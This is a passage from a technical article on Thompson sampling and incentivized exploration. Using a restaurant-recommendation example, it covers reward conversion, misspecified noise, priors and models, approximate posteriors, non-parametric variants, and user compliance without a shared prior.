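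### Replacing ratings with coin tosses

For ratings between 0 and 1, the platform doesn't have to guess which family of distributions the ratings come from. When a diner gives a rating of $r$, the platform tosses a coin that shows 1 with probability $r$ and 0 otherwise. It then updates on the toss and ignores the rating. Averaged over diners, the tosses are Bernoulli with mean equal to the restaurant's mean rating, whatever the distribution of ratings, so the Beta update is exactly right. Sellke and Slivkins use this step to extend their algorithms from 0/1 rewards to all rewards between 0 and 1.

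The coin toss also makes a higher reward stronger evidence that an arm is good, which part of the incentive proof requires. Raw ratings may not have this property. Suppose good restaurants always get 0.7, while bad ones get 1 from 20% of diners and 0 from the rest. A rating of 1 then proves that a restaurant is bad. After the coin toss, good restaurants produce a 1 with probability 0.7 and bad ones with probability 0.2, so a 1 is evidence that a restaurant is good. Users don't need any beliefs about the pattern of ratings, because the recommendations depend only on the tosses, but they still have to share the platform's prior over the means.

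The drawback is lost information. In this example, the platform could tell from any single rating whether the restaurant is good, but if it starts with even odds, a toss that shows 1 raises the probability of a good restaurant to only 0.78.

The loss can also be large in more ordinary cases. Suppose B's ratings average 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the platform wants to know whether B is better than A, which averages 0.6. After 100 ratings, B's average has a standard error of 0.01, half the gap between B and A. The tosses have a standard deviation of 0.49, so reaching the same precision with them takes about 2,400 visits.

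Sellke and Slivkins prove their lower bound on the number of rounds only for 0/1 rewards, because raw ratings can contain much more information. A single rating could in principle encode an arm's exact mean in its digits.

### Ratings noisier than the draws allow

A coin toss can't replace rewards with no upper limit, such as profits, but a principal can use Gaussian draws for these. Feng and colleagues state a logarithmic regret bound for every noise level $\sigma$, but it fails when $\sigma$ is above 1. The variance of their draws is $1/n_i$ and doesn't change with $\sigma$.

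The problem arises when the best arm has a bad start. Suppose two restaurants have mean ratings of 10 and 8, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 2. In about one run in 740, the better restaurant's first rating is 4 or lower. Thompson sampling's draws for that restaurant then have a standard deviation of only 1, so they beat a rival with a well-established mean of 8 less than once in 30,000 rounds. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1, a first rating that low would occur in about one run in a billion.

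Over longer runs, these failures become rarer, but too slowly to offset the larger loss from each one. With a standard deviation of 2, expected regret grows nearly as fast as $T^{3/4}$, if not faster. Widening the draws to a variance of $\sigma^2/n_i$ solves the problem, but the principal then needs an upper bound on the noise, as it would for UCB.

Other algorithms have similar weaknesses. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) cites a result by Fan and Glynn that bandit algorithms optimised for a particular reward model are fragile even when the model is slightly wrong.

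### When none of the candidate models is right

Some platforms choose among a few complete models of the world instead of learning each arm's mean separately. If one model is true, evidence tends to raise the platform's belief in it. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (2015) analyses a case with two arms and two models, one of which is true. Its bounds imply that the platform's belief in the true model has at most an 11% chance of falling to 0.1 before it rises to 0.9, if the platform starts with even odds.

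Dai and colleagues study what happens when neither model is true. Each round, Thompson sampling draws one model from the posterior and picks the arm that the model ranks first. That choice determines what data the platform sees next. With two arms and Gaussian noise, the outcome depends on which model fits each arm better. Two examples show how this can go wrong:

| | Model 1: A / B | Model 2: A / B | Truth: A / B |
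|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 0.6 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.8 |
| Self-defeating | 0.9 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 0.65 / 0.55 |

In the self-confirming case, model 1 ranks A first, and visits to A support model 1 because 0.5 is closer to 0.6 than to 0.2. Visits to B likewise support model 2, which ranks B first. The platform eventually settles on one model, and which one depends on chance. If it settles on model 1, it sends almost everyone to A and loses 0.3 per diner, even with unlimited data.

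In the self-defeating case, visits to A support model 2, which leads the platform to send diners to B, and visits to B support model 1, which leads it to send them back to A, so its beliefs never settle. Here the two effects are equally strong, so each restaurant gets half of the diners in the long run, and the average loss is 0.05 per diner.

In a third case, one model fits both arms better. The platform then settles on that model, and the long-run loss depends on whether the model ranks the truly better arm first. When the list of models is long, Dai and colleagues expect beliefs to settle on one model or a small group more often than they keep moving among all of them.

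Separate Beta priors avoid these traps if the platform converts its ratings to coin tosses. Every mean between 0 and 1 remains possible, and a visit to A doesn't change the platform's beliefs about B.

### Priors that almost exclude the best arm

Even with a correct reward model, a confident prior can keep Thompson sampling from ever trying the best arm. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out that the standard regret bounds for fixed means rely on diffuse priors, which ensure that the algorithm explores every arm enough.

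*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe arms that succeed half the time and risky arms that might succeed 75% of the time. The algorithm's prior gives each risky arm only a $1/T^2$ chance of being that good, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With 1,000 rounds and one risky arm, the algorithm has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever trying it. If the arm is good, the algorithm loses 0.25 in expected reward in almost every round.

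A small error in the prior does less damage over a short run. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to the same event. If this distance is $\epsilon$, the means differ by at most $B$, and there are $H$ rounds, using the wrong prior changes Thompson sampling's expected total reward by at most

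$$2H^2\epsilon B.$$

One factor of $H$ arises because the wrong prior can change the choice in any round, and the other because a changed choice affects the data and therefore every later round.

If a news site makes ten recommendations to a new reader before the reader leaves, with $\epsilon$ = 0.001 and $B$ = 1, it loses at most 0.2 clicks by using the wrong prior. From 500 rounds on, the bound is no better than the obvious limit of one click per round. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the growth with $H^2$ is unavoidable for the worst priors. The uniform and Beta(1,2) priors in the restaurant example are 0.25 apart, so the bound is uninformative by the second diner.

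The same paper shows that taking several draws per arm and keeping the highest can make the choice more sensitive to the prior. With $k$ draws, the bound on the change in each round's choice is $k$ times as large, so Thompson sampling, which takes a single draw, is the least sensitive version.

Simulations with broad priors are more encouraging. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) tested Gaussian, t, exponential and beta priors. Regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds with all four, although heavy-tailed and lopsided priors made the early results more variable. These tests don't cover a prior that almost excludes the best arm.

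A platform with many similar tasks can estimate its prior from earlier ones, an approach that Simchowitz and colleagues call Bayesian meta-learning. A restaurant platform could use records of past openings to set its prior for the next one. This would improve the platform's beliefs, but it wouldn't change the diners' beliefs unless the diners also learned about those records.

### Approximate posteriors

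With complex reward models, the platform often can't calculate the posterior exactly and has to sample from an approximation. *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (2019) proves that even a very accurate approximation can cause regret that grows in proportion to $T$. The approximation in the proof removes from the posterior every case in which one particular arm is best and rescales the remaining probabilities.

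Suppose the platform gives B a 1% chance of being better than A. An approximation that drops the cases where B is better changes the distribution by only 0.01 in total variation. Exact Thompson sampling would send about one diner in a hundred to B and could discover a mistake, but the approximate version never sends anyone there. Adding some uniformly random choices fixes some cases of this kind, but it also brings back the separately marked experiments that Thompson sampling normally avoids.

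Other remedies change how the algorithm samples or how it uses the posterior. *Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) describes earlier work in which a sampling method based on Langevin dynamics achieves optimal regret for fixed means. The paper itself modifies Bayesian UCB, which ranks arms by a high quantile of the posterior instead of a random draw from it. Its results depend only on the size of the approximation error, not on the method that produced it.

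Compliance is less sensitive to this kind of error. In the restaurant example with a shared uniform prior, a diner who hears "B" after ten visits expects to gain 0.15, and would still comply if the approximation changed the chance of recommending B by as much as 0.1 for every possible record. An approximation that stops the platform from ever recommending B can greatly increase regret, but it leaves diners with no recommendation of B to refuse.

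### Versions without a parametric model

Riou and Honda's non-parametric Thompson sampling assumes nothing about the reward distribution except its bounds. *Sharp Deviations Bounds for Dirichlet Weighted Sums* (2023) describes the algorithm, which in each round takes a randomly weighted average of each arm's past rewards and picks the arm with the highest average. It also adds one artificial reward of 1 to each arm's record, so that an arm with a bad start can still get a high average.

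Suppose a restaurant has ratings of 0.2 and 0.8, plus the artificial 1. Random weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 give an average of 0.56, and the next round's weights might give 0.8. As ratings accumulate, the weighted averages vary less. If all the ratings are 0 or 1, with $s$ ones and $f$ zeros, the weighted average has a Beta($s+1$, $f$) distribution, which is nearly the distribution that ordinary Thompson sampling would draw from.

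Riou and Honda's multinomial version is for ratings with a fixed set of possible values, such as one to five stars. It uses a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. For each arm, the algorithm draws a probability for each star rating and calculates the resulting mean. It then picks the arm with the highest mean. This version can distinguish a restaurant that always gets three stars from one that gets ones and fives, a difference the coin toss would discard.

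*From Optimality to Robustness* (2021) extends random weights to rewards without a known upper limit. One version replaces an arm's highest rewards with their average, so that a single extreme value can't dominate. It compares each arm with the current leader and, instead of the fixed 1, adds a bonus value based on how far the arm's rewards fell below the leader's average.

*Bayesian Nonparametric Thompson Sampling for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) fits each arm's rewards with a mixture of Gaussians, adding components as needed. In tests that included reward distributions with several peaks and rewards contaminated by outliers, the method performed about as well as an algorithm given the true reward model. The paper leaves a formal regret analysis to future work.

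None of these papers gives an incentive guarantee. Riou and Honda's non-parametric method doesn't draw from a posterior, so its choices don't match the probability that each arm is best, and Sellke and Slivkins's argument doesn't apply. The multinomial version does draw from a posterior and is more promising, but users would have to share a prior over the probabilities of the five possible star ratings instead of over a single mean.

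### Compliance without a shared prior

The approximate equilibrium that Ramalingam and colleagues prove for users who are unsure of their place in line doesn't need a shared prior. Its strength depends on how plausible each user finds each arm. Suppose a user gives every arm at least a probability $\alpha$ of beating all the others by at least $\Delta$, believes that quality is fixed, and could be anywhere in a window of $L$ places. With $K$ arms, the most this user can expect to gain by ignoring a particular recommendation is

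$$\frac{x}{\alpha(1-x/\Delta)},\qquad x=r+2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2K)}{L}},$$

where $r$ is the bound on the algorithm's average regret in the window. The numerator limits the average loss. The denominator is the least probability that the user will hear the recommendation at all. An algorithm with low regret has to recommend an arm most of the time when that arm is clearly the best, so a plausible arm can't be a rare recommendation.

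Ramalingam and colleagues apply this to Exp4.S, an algorithm whose regret bound holds over every window of rounds even when rewards change arbitrarily. Its average regret over a window of $L$ rounds is at most of order $\sqrt{TK\ln(TK)}/L$.

Diners with a Beta(1,2) prior put probability 0.12 on B beating A by at least 0.05. If they could be anywhere in a sequence of a million diners, and the constant in the regret bound is 1, they could gain at most about 0.09 by disobeying. With 100 million diners, the limit falls to 0.008. By comparison, a platform that knew their prior could get exact compliance with Thompson sampling after a handful of paid visits to B.

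The bound is even weaker for narrower windows. For Ramalingam and colleagues' customer who knows her place to within about 500, the same calculation bounds average regret by 1.7, although rewards can't exceed 1. Tuning Exp4.S to windows of 1,000 places lowers the bound to 0.12, but the algorithm then no longer guarantees low regret over the whole run. The result therefore applies as the number of users grows, and it guarantees little in this example.

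The method can handle beliefs that quality changes, as long as the changes are slow. A user who could be anywhere in line can be treated as landing in a random short window, then at a random place within it. If users comply in every window, they comply overall, so quality only has to stay nearly constant within each window. With a million users, this allows quality to change by almost 0.001 per round instead of almost 0.000001.

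When users believe that quality is fixed, the argument extends to Thompson sampling, which Ramalingam and colleagues don't analyse. No round then has a negative expected loss, so the loss within a user's window can't exceed the algorithm's total regret. If Thompson sampling loses at most 100 satisfied diners in a million, whatever B's quality, its average loss in any window of 10,000 places is at most 0.01. This requires a regret bound that holds for fixed means, so the algorithm's prior need not be correct.

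### Users who consider several priors

*On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* keeps the assumption that users know their place in line but lets them consider a set of priors without assigning probabilities to them. Users never knowingly choose a dominated arm, meaning one for which some other arm is at least as good under every prior in the set and strictly better under at least one.

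The restaurant example shows how this works. Suppose diners think that either the uniform prior or Beta(1,2) could be right, while the platform uses the uniform prior. A diner who hears "B" expects the following from B, compared with 0.6 from A:

| Visits to B so far | Under the uniform prior | Under Beta(1,2) | Undominated choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | A |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.47 | A or B |
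| 8 | 0.74 | 0.602 | B |

After two visits, whether diners comply depends on how they choose between undominated arms. The paper considers obedient users, who follow any undominated recommendation, and autonomous users, who may choose any undominated arm. It also lets the platform send messages other than recommendations.

Its results apply to arms that give the same reward every time, so one try reveals an arm's reward. In one example, arm 1's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, and arm 2's is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Each user has a 50% chance of having seen the full history, and the platform doesn't know which users have. If arm 1's reward is above 0.4, informed users won't try arm 2, so a platform that makes only recommendations every user would accept can never explore it. Overall, this lowers the average reward per user by 0.072.

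The platform can do better by repeatedly recommending arm 2 until an uninformed user accepts, which takes only a few attempts on average. But if every user sees the full history, no message can help, and the platform keeps losing 0.072 per user.

Autonomy can also prevent exploration when users have no outside information. In another example, there are two possible priors. Under one, arm 1 yields 0 and arm 2 yields 0.5, and under the other these rewards are reversed. Under both, arm 3 yields either 0.25 or 0.55 with equal probability. Obedient users would try arm 3 first. If it yielded 0.25, they would follow a recommendation to try arm 1, which would reveal the best arm. Autonomous users may stay with arm 3 forever, because neither of the other arms is better under both priors. This lowers the average reward per user by 0.125.

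More informative messages sometimes solve such problems. Suppose arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5 and arm 2's reward is uniform between 0 and 1, so the first user may choose either. If that user tries arm 2, the platform tells the second user the reward. Otherwise, it sends a random number above 0.5. A second user who sees 0.7 can't tell whether the number is real or random. Arm 2 is better than arm 1 if the number is real and equally good on average if it is random, so arm 1 is dominated and the second user tries arm 2.

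This solution depends on users responding to small advantages. The paper also considers users who won't switch for a gain below some fixed threshold. It constructs a case in which the platform can learn the best arm with ordinary users, but users with such a threshold may stay with an inferior arm forever, whatever the platform tells them.

All these results are about particular examples, and the paper doesn't provide a general algorithm or analyse Thompson sampling. It leaves open what a platform can achieve with autonomous users when rewards are noisy.
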